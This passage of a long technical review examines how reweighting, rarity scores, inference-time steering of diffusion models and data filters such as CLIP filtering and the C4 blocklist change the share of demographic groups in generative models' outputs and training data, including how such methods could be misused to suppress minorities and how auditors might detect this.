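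In the log density ratio, a low "realness" rating counts as a sign that the generator already makes too many such images. A discriminator that gives Black faces low ratings could therefore direct training away from them even when the generator produced too few. This is only a hypothesis about the FFHQ result, because Lee and colleagues used the earlier StyleGAN2 and the variance term may offset the error. If the problem does occur, a developer without group labels could not easily detect it.

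### Reversing the score

Lee and colleagues warn that "an abuser might instead be able to remove such minor subgroup samples" and so make the generator more biased. How well this would work depends on how sharply the score separates a group from everyone else, which varies widely between groups. Images with hats have an average score of 3.651 and those without average 2.164, a ratio of 1.69. For pale skin, the averages are almost the same, at 2.240 and 2.238.

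The share formula roughly estimates the effects of reweighting if every image in a group has the group's average score. Sampling in proportion to the score would raise images with hats from 4.8% to 7.9% of the training examples, and sampling in inverse proportion would lower them to 2.9%. Images with pale skin would stay at 4.3% either way. By comparison, the 99/1 reference dataset in the earlier example cut a group from 10% to 1%. The formula misses some effects, since pale skin's share of the outputs rose by nearly a third after correction even though the score barely distinguished it from other images.

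An abuser could instead delete the highest-scoring images. That would remove more, but not necessarily the people the abuser wanted to remove. The highest-scoring CelebA photographs tend to show hats, glasses or unusual hair colours, and the highest-scoring CIFAR-10 images have odd shapes or backgrounds. The score identifies images that are hard to learn, which need not correspond to a social group, so it is an imprecise way to target people. Someone who already had labels for a group would gain little from it.

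A crude filter can still affect many rare groups at once, and researchers have used one to improve image quality. In *Instance Selection for GANs*, DeVries, Drozdzal and Taylor (2020) worked with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They measured how crowded the area around each training image was in a space of visual features, and discarded the half of the dataset that lay in the sparsest regions of each category. The FID of a GAN trained on the remainder improved from 21.4 to 12.6, while recall fell only from 0.62 to 0.59. For a larger model, training time dropped from 14.8 days to 3.7.

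DeVries and colleagues acknowledge that their method amplifies dataset bias and that the generator may completely ignore poorly represented examples. They recommend balancing the dataset first. They did not measure the effect on groups of people, but their results show that removing low-density samples makes the images look better and training take less compute, so a developer might do it without wanting to exclude anyone.

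Later papers apply rarity scores to diffusion models. *Self-Improving Diffusion Classifiers with Minority Preference Optimization* (2026) rewards a model during fine-tuning for generating images from sparse regions, while *Beyond Generative Priors* (2026) steers generation towards rare images without further training.

### Finding rare attributes inside text-to-image models

A discrepancy score ranks images but does not show what makes them rare. RAIGen, Sreelatha and colleagues' method for finding a model's minority attributes, also describes those attributes in words.

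For a prompt such as "a photo of a doctor", the researchers generate 5,000 images and record some of the numbers the model computes internally. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites these numbers as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature tends to correspond to something recognisable, but ordinary sparse autoencoders often split one concept into several features, such as one for the left eye and another for the right. The researchers therefore use a version that learns features at several levels of detail, and keep only the coarsest level.

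Each feature i receives a minority score,

s_i = d_i (1 − ν_i),

where ν_i is the proportion of images in which the feature is active. The distinctiveness d_i measures how far the images that activate the feature lie from the average image for the prompt, according to CLIP, a model that represents the content of images as numbers. Both quantities are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A feature with a distinctiveness of 0.8 scores 0.72 if its rescaled frequency is 0.1, but only 0.08 if it is 0.9. A language model then describes each high-scoring feature from the images that activate it most.

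The score needs both rarity and distinctiveness. When the researchers ranked features for the doctor prompt by rarity alone, 62.5% of the top features had no recognisable meaning. Ranking by distinctiveness alone cut this to 10%, but the attributes it found were more common, appearing in 26% of images on average. With the combined score, 20% of the features had no recognisable meaning and the attributes appeared in 15% of images.

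For doctors, the rare attributes included being a woman, but also appearing in a framed portrait or in front of a medical chart. For assistants, they included cats and dogs. Like the discrepancy score, RAIGen finds both groups of people and incidental objects, but its descriptions let a person tell them apart. Across ten occupations, the attributes appeared in about 20% of the images from two versions of Stable Diffusion. In a study of five occupations, 25 participants counted the attributes in sets of ten images. The average count per set ranged from 0.7 for chief executives to 2.6 for sheriffs.

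All the models tested date from before 2025. Among three versions of Stable Diffusion, the oldest heavily underrepresented women and Black people as doctors, and the next version partly corrected this. The largest and most recent version placed most doctors in similar clinical offices, a loss of variety that counting only gender and race would not have revealed.

### Suppressing the majority

Reducing a dominant group can benefit the other groups unequally. Sreelatha and colleagues tested this with SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, without using the autoencoder. They generated 500 images each of doctors and managers, and a classifier labelled 95.6% of the doctors and 87.0% of the managers as white. They then repeated the test with a description of white people as the negative prompt, which lists things for the model to avoid. The white share fell substantially. The share of Black people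 rose sharply, but that of East Asian people rose only modestly.

Even exact reweighting would raise minority groups' shares unevenly. Suppose a majority makes up 90% of the outputs and two minorities make up 8% and 2%. Reducing the majority's weight until its share is 50% raises the minorities to 40% and 10%, gains of 32 and 8 percentage points, because the ratio between them does not change. A negative prompt may shift the proportions less predictably, since it works through the model's associations with words. In either case, a developer who checks only that the majority has shrunk could overlook a group that is still rare.

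Suppressing one minority mostly increases the majority's share. In the same example, removing the 8% group would raise the majority from 90% to 98% and the other minority only from 2% to 2.2%.

### Auditors and censors

Finding underrepresented samples without labels is probably more useful to auditors than to censors, because auditors often do not know which attributes a model neglects. Censors usually start with a group or symbol in mind, and other researchers had already used sparse autoencoders to suppress concepts chosen in advance.

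RAIGen could still help a censor find unexpected content, because it supplies a description of a rare attribute and the internal feature associated with it. Sreelatha and colleagues note that practitioners can decide whether to amplify or suppress what they find. In their experiments, they only amplify the discovered attributes, by adding the descriptions to prompts. In the paper's impact statement, they warn of stereotyped imagery and propaganda but do not mention erasure.

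Erasing an attribute that is already rare would also be hard to notice. If it normally appears in one image in ten, a sample of ten images has a 35% chance of containing none even without any suppression. With 50 images, that chance falls to 0.5%, so an auditor who knows which attribute to look for can detect its loss with a sample of about that size.

RAIGen cannot reveal a group that the model never learned to represent. The researchers also asked a language model which minorities to expect, and it suggested examples such as non-binary cashiers and Hispanic teachers. For occupation prompts, the attributes it suggested appeared in only 2.1% of images, a far smaller share than for the attributes RAIGen found. An auditor therefore also needs an outside list of groups, especially to detect complete erasure.

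The need for access to the model's internal activations limits who can use the method more than computing time does. Analysing one prompt takes about 72 minutes on a single high-end graphics processor, mostly to generate images. Anyone can obtain the activations from an openly released model, whether to audit it or to censor it. If a company offers its model only through a website or programming interface, outside auditors need the company's permission to use the method, but the company can use it without asking anyone.

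## Changing proportions when the model generates

Reweighting requires the training data and enough computing power to train a generator. People who have neither can still change the mix of images a finished diffusion model produces by altering the steps that turn noise into an image, without changing the model's parameters. Anyone who can download and run an open model can do this, whether to bring back rare images or to remove them.

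Between 2023 and 2025, Soobin Um and Jong Chul Ye of KAIST in South Korea developed three such methods with colleagues. All three steer generation towards low-density samples, which are images from regions where the data are sparse, without requiring anyone to name a group. In each paper, they warn that reversing a setting would suppress these images.

### Minority guidance

The first method exploits the way a diffusion model's predictions from very noisy images lean towards common ones. Um, Lee and Ye (2023), in *Don't Play Favorites*, added heavy noise to CelebA photographs and had a model restore them in a single step. The model recovered the pose and gender of typical faces, but it replaced unusual features with common ones. The researchers turned this error into a "minority score":

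l(x₀) = E[ d(x₀, x̂₀) ].

Here x₀ is the original image, x̂₀ is the model's restoration, d measures how different the two are, and E is the average over random noise. The highest-scoring CelebA photographs show hats and glasses, much like the photographs Lee and colleagues identified with their discrepancy score.

A developer then sorts the training images into levels, from the most common (level 0) to the rarest, and trains a classifier to predict the level of a noisy image. During generation, the classifier adjusts s(x_t), the direction in which the network would change the noisy image x_t:

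ŝ(x_t) = s(x_t) + w ∇log p(l̃|x_t).

The added term points towards images that the classifier would assign to level l̃, and w sets its strength.

Um and colleagues tested the method by comparing its output with the rarest real images, those farthest from their nearest neighbours. On CelebA, FID against these images fell from 75.05 with ordinary sampling to 26.98. A version guided by human labels for features such as glasses lowered it only to 51.66. The method also worked on brain scans, where FID fell from 21.71 to 19.73 and recall rose from 0.37 to 0.47. The rare scans show degenerative disease, and extra examples could help train diagnostic software.

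The choice of l̃ determines whether the method amplifies or suppresses minority features. In their ethics statement, Um and colleagues warn that someone could choose a low l̃ to suppress them. In one of their experiments, increasing w with l̃ set to 0 had this effect, concentrating the outputs in the densest regions.

### Guidance without a classifier

The classifier is a practical obstacle. Um and Ye (2024), in *Self-Guided Generation of Minority Samples Using Diffusion Models*, put the cost of training one for small ImageNet pictures at 40 days on a V100 graphics processor, and the training also requires many real images. Their replacement needs only the finished model. Partway through generation, the model predicts a clean image x̂₀ from the current noisy one. The program adds fresh noise to this prediction, and the model restores it again, giving x̂₀′. If the two differ a lot, the image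 probably has unusual features. The score for the noisy image x_t is

L(x_t) = E[ d(x̂₀, x̂₀′) ],

and each step of the noise removal becomes

x_{t−1} = ordinary step + w Σ_t ∇L(x_t).

The last term moves the image towards a higher score. Its strength depends on w and on Σ_t, the variance of the random noise in that step. Σ_t shrinks as the image nears completion, so the term weakens before it can spoil fine details.

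Um and Ye interpret this as sampling from the model's distribution multiplied by e^L, so that images with high scores become more common. With a strength of w, the factor is e^(wL). Suppose every image in a group scores 2.2 higher than every image outside it. With w = 1, the group's odds rise by a factor of e^2.2, or about 9, and a 10% share becomes 50%. With w = −1, its odds fall by the same factor and its share drops to 1.2%. Relative weights of 9 and 1/9 produced the same shares in the reweighting example. Real scores overlap between groups, so the effect on any one group would usually be weaker.

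Um and Ye name negative values of w as the potential misuse, but they also show a use for positive ones. They trained a classifier to recognise 40 attributes in CelebA. Adding 50,000 images from their sampler to the training data raised the classifier's F1 score, a combined measure of accuracy, from 0.746 to 0.757, while adding 50,000 ordinary generated images lowered it to 0.742.

### Boost-and-Skip

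Um, Kim and Ye (2025), in *Boost-and-Skip*, got a similar effect by changing only the start of the process. A diffusion model normally starts from random numbers with a variance of 1. Their method draws the numbers from a wider distribution and skips the first few steps of noise removal:

x(T_skip) ~ N(0, γ²I), where γ > 1 and T_skip = T − Δ.

T is the usual starting point, Δ is the amount skipped and γ is the noise scale. Wider noise includes more extreme starting values, which tend to lead to unusual images. Wider noise alone has little effect, because the first steps of the normal process erase almost all influence of the starting value. On CelebA, FID against rare images was 84.98 with ordinary sampling, 81.75 with wider noise alone, 55.15 with skipping alone and 23.56 with both. The result is sensitive to γ, and raising γ² from 4 to 9 raised FID to 219.

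For data that follow a bell curve, Um and colleagues derive the exact result. If the data have variance σ², the outputs have variance

σ² + k²σ⁴(γ² − v)/v², where v = 1 + k²(σ² − 1),

and k is the fraction of the original signal that remains at the new starting point. Take σ² = 4 and k = 0.5. In the data, 4.6% of values lie more than 4 units from the mean. With γ² = 4, the proportion in the outputs is 12.9%, and with γ² = 0.5 it is 0.9%. When k is close to 0, as it is without skipping, γ makes almost no difference.

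Another limit is that the method relies on samplers that add fresh random noise at each step, which gradually corrects the errors caused by the unusual start. Samplers without this randomness tend to produce poor images.

The table compares the methods on 64 × 64-pixel ImageNet images, all run on one A100 GPU. The FID scores are again measured against rare real images.

| Method | FID | Seconds per image | Memory per image | Extra training |
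|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 18.37 | 0.99 | 86 MB | None |
| Minority guidance | 12.47 | 2.27 | 184 MB | More than 16 days |
| Self-guided sampling | 11.24 | 2.80 | 387 MB | None |
| Boost-and-Skip | 12.68 | 0.98 | 86 MB | None |

Over two years, the extra training needed to steer a model towards rare images fell from weeks to none. Steering away from them also stopped needing extra training, because the reversed setting uses the same calculation.

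### When suppression looks like better quality

*Boost-and-Skip* warns in its impact statement that someone could suppress minority features by combining γ below 1 with skipped steps. In an appendix, Um and colleagues test values below 1 on CelebA and describe the effect as "quality-enhancing". They measure precision, the proportion of generated images that resemble real ones, and two measures of diversity, recall and coverage.

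| Squared noise scale γ² | Precision | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.851 | 0.627 | 0.940 |
| 0.8 | 0.874 | 0.588 | 0.938 |
| 0.6 | 0.881 | 0.586 | 0.936 |
| 0.5 | 0.879 | 0.565 | 0.926 |

As γ² fell from 1.0 to 0.5, precision rose by 0.028 and recall fell by 0.062. A developer who looked only at precision would see an improvement, and one who also checked coverage would see only a slight loss.

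This is an example of the trade-off between quality and diversity. Generators usually draw common subjects better than rare ones, so producing fewer rare subjects raises average quality even if no individual image gets better. Suppose 90% of a generator's images show common subjects, and 95% of those look realistic, compared with 60% of the images of rare subjects. Then 91.5% of all its images look realistic. If the generator stops producing rare subjects, that share rises to 95%.

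Steering a model towards rare images can lower precision. On ImageNet, Boost-and-Skip raised recall from 0.53 to 0.61 but lowered precision from 0.79 to 0.74, both measured against rare real images.

Developers often trade diversity for quality without intending to exclude anyone. DeVries and colleagues did so when they discarded the sparsest half of their training images. Stronger guidance can also trade diversity for quality, and Um and colleagues suggest combining it with their method. A low value of γ in a developer's code is therefore weak evidence that the developer meant to suppress minorities.

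The CelebA test measured overall diversity, not the shares of demographic groups. Recall is the proportion of real images that the generator can match, so losing all bald people, about 2.2% of CelebA, would lower it by at most about 0.022. Recall fell by 0.062, which could reflect the loss of several groups of that size or a slight loss of variety in every group. Counting groups in the outputs with an attribute classifier would help show which occurred.

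Like the discrepancy score, low-density steering targets people imprecisely. In all three methods, the generator determines what counts as rare. *Beyond Generative Priors* instead uses a separate model that covers a broad range of images, to produce things that are rare in the real world, such as stealth aircraft. This changes which images count as rare but still does not single out a social group.

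### Steering named groups

Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, steer towards groups that a user names in words. The user fills in a lookup table that pairs subjects, such as firefighters, with descriptions, such as "female person" and "male person". When a prompt mentions a listed subject, the program picks one description at random to promote and suppresses the other. The noise that the model removes at each step becomes

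ε(z) + s_g [ε(z, p) − ε(z)] + F(z, e).

Here ε(z) is the model's noise prediction for the noisy image z without a prompt, and ε(z, p) is its prediction with the prompt p. The middle term is ordinary guidance with strength s_g, and F is the steering added using the descriptions e. The prompt does not change, and the rest of the picture stays much the same.

Friedrich and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with about 150 occupations and 250 images per occupation. Compared with images of the same occupations in LAION-5B, a web collection used to train the model, ordinary outputs exaggerated the gender imbalance for 56% of occupations, roughly matched it for 22%, and reduced it for 22%. With the random choice set to 50/50, the median share of women was within 4 percentage points of half, both for occupations that had leaned male and for those that had leaned female. Some occupations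 still missed the target. "Dishwasher" was difficult because the model often generated images of the machine.

The probability used in the random choice is set to the desired proportion. Friedrich and colleagues say they can shift a bias "in any direction yielding arbitrary proportions", and they mention 70/30 as an alternative to an even split, for instance to match a country's employment statistics. Suppose the steering succeeds 95% of the time in either direction. Setting the probability for women to 50% then produces 50% women, setting it to 70% produces 68%, and setting it to 0% produces 5%. Imperfect steering would leave a few women in the images even if someone tried to remove them all.

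Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge a "dual-use dilemma" in which a malicious user could amplify a model's biases and reduce its diversity. They call for ways to detect such use but do not provide one. Detection would be difficult because, in their view, deliberate imbalance is sometimes justified, as in advertisements that temporarily overrepresent a group to draw attention to discrimination.

Steering by a group's name is far more precise than steering by a rarity score, but it works only for groups the model can already depict. Instructions for non-binary people gave unreliable results, and "gay" often produced male couples, so the researchers had to ask for lesbian couples separately. This limits efforts to increase a group's share more than efforts to suppress it, because a group the model cannot draw is already missing from its images.

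### Setting exact proportions

Several newer methods let the user set a target distribution. In *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026), a language model rewrites a request for a doctor into separate prompts for doctors with light, medium and dark skin, and the image generator runs each prompt in proportion to the target. The target can be an even split, population statistics or the user's own figures. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) adjusts the numerical representation of the prompt during image generation. It is mainly designed for equal shares but supports any other proportions.

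The most direct evidence on skewed targets comes from Luan, Ng and Ling (2026), in *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion*. Their program generates a batch of faces, and a classifier estimates the share of each group. The program then works backwards through the generation steps to find small changes that bring the shares closer to the target, and repeats the process. It minimises

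KL(p̂ ‖ p_target) + (ρ/2) ∫ ‖u_t‖² dt,

where p̂ is the batch's estimated group shares, u_t is the change made at time t and ρ is the penalty for large changes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between two distributions.

The researchers used models trained on the FFHQ portraits, and they used four racial categories: Asian, Black, Indian, and a combined category for white, Middle Eastern and Latino people. The table shows results for their diffusion model, using the fairness discrepancy that Choi and colleagues introduced. Lower values are better for both measures.

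| Target | Discrepancy, unmodified | Discrepancy, steered | FID, unmodified | FID, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, equal | 0.052 | 0.009 | 50.70 | 48.37 |
| Gender, 2:8 | 0.37 | 0.017 | 48.58 | 46.52 |
| Race, equal | 0.65 | 0.038 | 50.70 | 45.57 |
| Race, 4:3:2:1 | 0.50 | 0.062 | 48.71 | 43.03 |
| Race, 1:1:4:4 | 0.84 | 0.075 | 51.45 | 46.53 |

The method matched skewed target proportions nearly as closely as equal ones, and FID improved every time. The FID scores do not favour balanced outputs, because Luan and colleagues compare the outputs with real images drawn in the target proportions. They measure the discrepancy between generated and target proportions with the same classifier that steers the images, so an independent classifier might find larger errors.

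None of these targets removes a group completely. The formula does not allow a target of zero, because the mismatch would be infinite, but it does allow very small targets. The formula can even push harder towards suppression than amplification. The mismatch is 0.14 when a group has 10% of the outputs and a target of 1%, but only 0.07 when it has 1% of the outputs and a target of 10%.

Luan and colleagues warn that malicious users could amplify social biases or manipulate how groups are represented. They add that images could look balanced in one attribute while hiding other harmful properties, and recommend auditing the results across subgroups. *FairGen*'s ethics statement, by contrast, treats the definition of a fair distribution as out of scope. *DreamReader* (2026), a toolkit for examining and steering text-to-image models, calls itself "inherently dual-use" and repeats the warning in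 its documentation.

The overall proportions can also be correct when individual pictures lack variety. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) shows that applying one shift to a whole image can make all four nurses belong to the same demographic group. If half of such images showed only women and half only men, the overall count would be balanced, but no picture would be mixed. The paper's method instead steers the region around each person separately, which raises the time per image from 7.8 seconds to between 12.3 and 16.8 seconds.

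In other work, the skew comes from the user's input. *Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching* (Meidler, Tolkowsky and Zuk, 2026) starts with a sketch of a man's face that a version of Stable Diffusion turns into portraits. A program makes small changes to the sketch until the portraits follow a chosen gender mix. For a target of 50% men, 49.3% of 2,000 portraits showed men, and for a target of 25%, 24.6% did. Finding such a sketch took 4.4 hours and 43 GB of graphics memory, but using it afterwards takes no special software. Someone who passed it on could skew other people's results from the same unmodified model, and an audit of that model with ordinary inputs would not reveal the skew.

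## Data filters that remove minority groups unintentionally

Developers usually discard much of the material they collect from the web before training a generative model. They do this with data filters, which are rules or models that remove examples from a dataset. Filtering is a form of reweighting that gives a weight of 1 to the examples it keeps and 0 to those it removes.

The share formula therefore applies to filters too. If a filter keeps a fraction k of a group's examples and a fraction m of everyone else's, the group's relative weight is

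w = k / m.

A filter that removes 90% of every group leaves the proportions unchanged, but one that removes 50% of a group's examples and 10% of all others gives the group a relative weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and cuts a 10% share to 5.8%. This weight depends on what the filter measures, such as rude words, nudity or a mismatch between a picture and its caption, so a filter can shrink a group's share without anyone intending it or knowing that the group is in the data.

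A developer can give extra weight to the examples that survive a filter, but reweighting can't restore a group if the filter has removed all of its examples.

### The DALL·E 2 case

In a 2022 post, OpenAI described how it removed violent and sexual images from the hundreds of millions of captioned pictures used to train its image generator DALL·E 2. Its researchers trained classifiers to recognise such images and set the thresholds to catch nearly all of them, even though this also flagged many acceptable images. They reasoned that it is easier to teach a model something new later than to make it forget something it has learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images broke no rule.

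To check the effects, the researchers trained two versions of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the first version produced more men than women, and the second produced almost only men. Filtering had also cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, but of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suggested two causes. The original images may have shown women in more sexualised contexts, and the classifiers may have been biased.

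The caption figures give women a relative weight of 0.86/0.94, or about 0.91. If women had appeared in 20% of the pictures of chief executives, that weight would have reduced their share to 18.6%. The average change in the captions is therefore too small to explain the result for "a ceo". The filters may have removed some kinds of pictures of women far more often than others, or the model may have amplified the change. OpenAI gave no image counts for the prompt, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

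OpenAI explained its remedy with a toy example. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. The remaining pictures are two-thirds cats and one-third dogs. Doubling the loss for every dog picture restores the even split.

For the real data, OpenAI took each image's weight from a classifier's odds, as in the density-ratio method of Choi and colleagues, with the unfiltered dataset as the reference. The classifier had to be fairly weak. Every image in the filtered dataset has passed the filter, so a classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would give them all the same weight and correct nothing. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier on top of a small version of CLIP, which could pick up broad categories but not the exact rule. In the toy example, a classifier that recognised only the species would give dogs a 60% probability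 of being from the unfiltered data and cats 43%. These odds give weights of 1.5 and 0.75, which have the required ratio of 2.

With the weights applied, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" in the captions were both within about 1% of their unfiltered values. OpenAI also fine-tuned the filtered model with the weights, and its outputs became much more like the unfiltered model's. The company called the keyword count a proxy because it measures captions, not generated images.

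The correction restored the proportions of the unfiltered data, which were already unfair. The model trained on that data drew more men than women as chief executives, and OpenAI said that fixing biases in the original data was beyond the scope of its work.

For its next model, DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation, partly to reduce the bias against generating women (*DALL·E 3 System Card*, 2023). The new model's pictures of people tended to show young, white women by default, so OpenAI had ChatGPT rewrite vague prompts to ask for more varied people.

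### CLIP filtering

Other filters look for quality instead of harm. For image generators, quality often means that the caption matches the picture. CLIP turns an image into one list of numbers, u, and its caption into another, v. The filter then computes their cosine similarity,

(u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

and keeps the pair if the result exceeds a threshold. The makers of LAION-5B, on which Stable Diffusion was trained, filtered their data this way.

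Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, repeated this step on 12.8 million image-caption pairs from DataComp, a public benchmark for building such datasets. They set the threshold at 0.243, which keeps the top 30%. The data had no demographic labels, so they inferred groups from words in the captions, faces and the websites' locations. For faces, they started with 100,000 images and analysed about 11,000 that showed exactly one face.

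| Pairs | Kept | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30% | 70% |
| English captions | 48% | 52% |
| Captions with "woman" or "women" | 61% | 39% |
| Men's faces | 28% | 72% |
| Women's faces | 25% | 75% |
| Black men's faces | 35% | 65% |
| Black women's faces | 29% | 71% |

The figures for faces rely on labels that Hong and colleagues assigned by using CLIP itself to compare each face with a set of labelled portraits. Captions that mention women often pass the filter, probably because they are in English and name something visible. Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" passed less often than those with other identity words, although nobody trained CLIP to detect offensive content.

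The largest differences were between languages. English captions made up 35.5% of the sample. If the whole sample passed at the usual rate of 30%, captions in other languages passed at about 20%, and English rose to 57% of the filtered data. This is unsurprising because CLIP learned from English captions. The country-specific web addresses with the highest pass rates were mainly Western, and those with the lowest were mainly non-Western. This gap narrowed when Hong and colleagues looked only at English text, so language explains part of it.

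### Exclusion amplification

Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for cases in which a filter removes a larger proportion of examples from a group that is already underrepresented in the raw data. A commercial face-analysis program counted 42.1% more men's faces than women's before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. Women's share of the faces fell from 41% to 38%, a weight of 0.87 relative to men. Rarer languages also passed the filter less often.

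The results for race did not fit this pattern. White people's faces made up 66.8% of those labelled, yet the filter excluded them at a higher rate than Black or Latino people's faces. It excluded Asian people's faces at the highest rate. The term therefore describes some of the results but not CLIP filtering in general.

Developers often apply several filters in a row. If the filters act independently, their relative weights multiply, so five filters that each have a relative weight of 0.87 would halve a group's odds. An audit of any one filter would show only a modest effect.

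Hong and colleagues caution that their labels are guesses and that CLIP may favor some groups' pictures only because they come from websites with better captions. Either way, a model trained on the filtered data is trained on fewer pictures of the groups that the filter removes more often.

Collecting more data does not solve the problem. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, trained image-recognition models on up to 100 billion image-text pairs and found that filtering with CLIP still significantly reduced cultural diversity at that scale. Without quality filtering, moving from 10 billion to 100 billion different pairs with the same amount of computation raised one model's accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7% at identifying where photographs of household life were taken. The larger dataset made no significant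 difference on standard tests, which centre on Western content, so a developer who relied on those tests would have little reason to keep the rarer material.

### Blocklists and quality filters for text

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) had found similar effects in text some years earlier. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* examined C4, a collection of web pages used to train Google's T5 language model. C4's makers had deleted every page containing any word on a blocklist originally compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English. It was also more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. Only about 31% of the removed pages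 were largely sexual, while others dealt with medicine, law or politics.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to find out who had written the sites, then tested ten filters for quality or for English text. Several filters gave low scores to English pages from Asia. When each filter removed only its lowest-scoring pages, one of the language detectors was 2.4 times as likely to discard a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of these pages mixed English with another language, and others contained names that the detector misclassified as foreign text.

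The quality filters mostly sorted pages by topic. A filter trained to recognise pages like those linked from Reddit gave high scores to game developers' pages and low scores to home inspectors' pages. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on average, but a country's economic output had no significant relationship with the scores of its pages. The results do not support the idea that filters always disadvantage the less powerful, since individuals' pages, for instance, scored better than those of organisations.

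### African American Language in 12 datasets

Newer filters often use a trained model instead of a list of words. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 of them on African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans speak and that has its own grammar. Its "habitual be", as in "He be driving", describes something a person does regularly.

They first used the same classifier as Dodge and colleagues to measure how much of this variety 12 openly available datasets contain. Its share ranged from 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, which has relatively little filtering, to 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text from the larger FineWeb collection. The share in FineWeb was about 0.03%, so the educational filter cut it roughly thirtyfold. The filter came close to erasing the variety, although its purpose is unrelated to dialect.

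The share of African American Language in C4 was 0.11% before the blocklist and 0.07% after it. The blocklist was not the main reason the share was so low. Natural conversation in African American Language seldom appears on the web as text, and Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters. The blocklist also made sentences that leave out "is" or "are", such as "He at home", far less common, though they had been the most common type before filtering.

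The researchers compared the 16 filters on equal numbers of texts from RedPajama-v2 that the classifier had labelled with high confidence as African American Language or White Mainstream English. Thirteen filters gave the African American Language texts lower average scores, which makes those texts more likely to be removed. Two of the three exceptions were trained with Wikipedia among their examples of good text. The comparison covers only average scores, so it does not show how many texts each filter would remove at a threshold a developer might use.

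The classifier is a weak point in these results. Three native speakers of African American Language read a sample of C4 texts that it had labelled as that variety. They found identifiable features of the variety in 44.7% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability of 50–60%, but in only 23.0% of those to which it gave a probability above 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. If RedPajama-v2 contains similar material, some of the texts that the filters scored poorly may have been junk. The same problem could affect the 42% figure for C4.

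The readers found features of African American Language in some of the filtered C4 texts, but they judged 51% of those texts unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the style on social media. Giving such texts more weight would raise the measured share of African American Language while teaching the model a caricature of it.

### Harm filters and quality filters compared

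Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared seven filters on the same web text. They took five samples of about 103,000 documents each and searched them for people listed in Wikidata, a public database that records gender and place of birth. They found about 128,000 mentions in each sample. They classified the people mentioned as men or women, and as "Western" or "post-colonial", a category that also includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the percentage of each group's mentions that each filter removed.

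| Filter | Western women | Post-colonial women | Western men | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 4.2% | 3.0% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Perspective API (toxicity) | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText (hate speech) | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.52% | 0.21% | 0.22% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 12.7% | 11.2% | 15.1% | 17.2% |
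| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 33.1% | 33.4% | 44.6% | 42.6% |

The first five filters look for harmful content, and each affected one of the two groups of women most. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters systematically make women more underrepresented. However, the effect on the overall proportions is very small. Women account for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and 21.2% after the C4 blocklist, the strictest of the five.

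The two quality filters remove far more text, and they remove more mentions of men. Women's share rises to 24.7% after the Reddit-based filter. That filter still kept 69.3% of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged, so the rise is not a sign that it protects anyone. The Wikipedia-based filter kept more than 90% of the flagged sentences.

Averages can also hide larger losses within a group. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, though it is not among the most common occupations for Western women in the full data. The test covers only people notable enough for Wikidata, so it shows little about how filters treat text about ordinary people.

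### Does filtering protect the groups it removes?

Some of the web's material about women and minorities is abuse or pornography, and a model trained on it may reproduce it. OpenAI warned that without its filters, DALL·E 2 might produce explicit images even for innocent prompts. Removing such material can benefit these groups even as it reduces their share of the training data.

A fall in a group's share is therefore not proof of harm, and judging a filter requires looking at what it removed. Suppose that 20% of the documents about a group are abusive, compared with 2% of all other documents. A perfect filter would remove all the abusive documents and nothing else, giving the group a relative weight of 0.8/0.98, or 0.82. That is a larger drop than CLIP filtering caused for women's faces, but the group would lose only documents it is better off without.

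The C4 blocklist does remove some abuse. Deas and colleagues found higher rates of stereotyping and inappropriate text in the version of C4 without the blocklist. Dodge and colleagues read a small sample of removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and classed 22% and 36% respectively as neither offensive nor sexual. By that count, most were offensive or sexual, though sexual pages are not necessarily abusive.

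But the blocklist also fails to remove much objectionable text. Of the African American Language texts that remained in C4, the native speakers judged 28.9% inappropriate for a language model to generate and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes. Many contained blocklisted words with altered spellings or asterisks. These percentages are rough, because the speakers agreed little more than chance would predict on what was inappropriate, and no more than chance on what was stereotyping.

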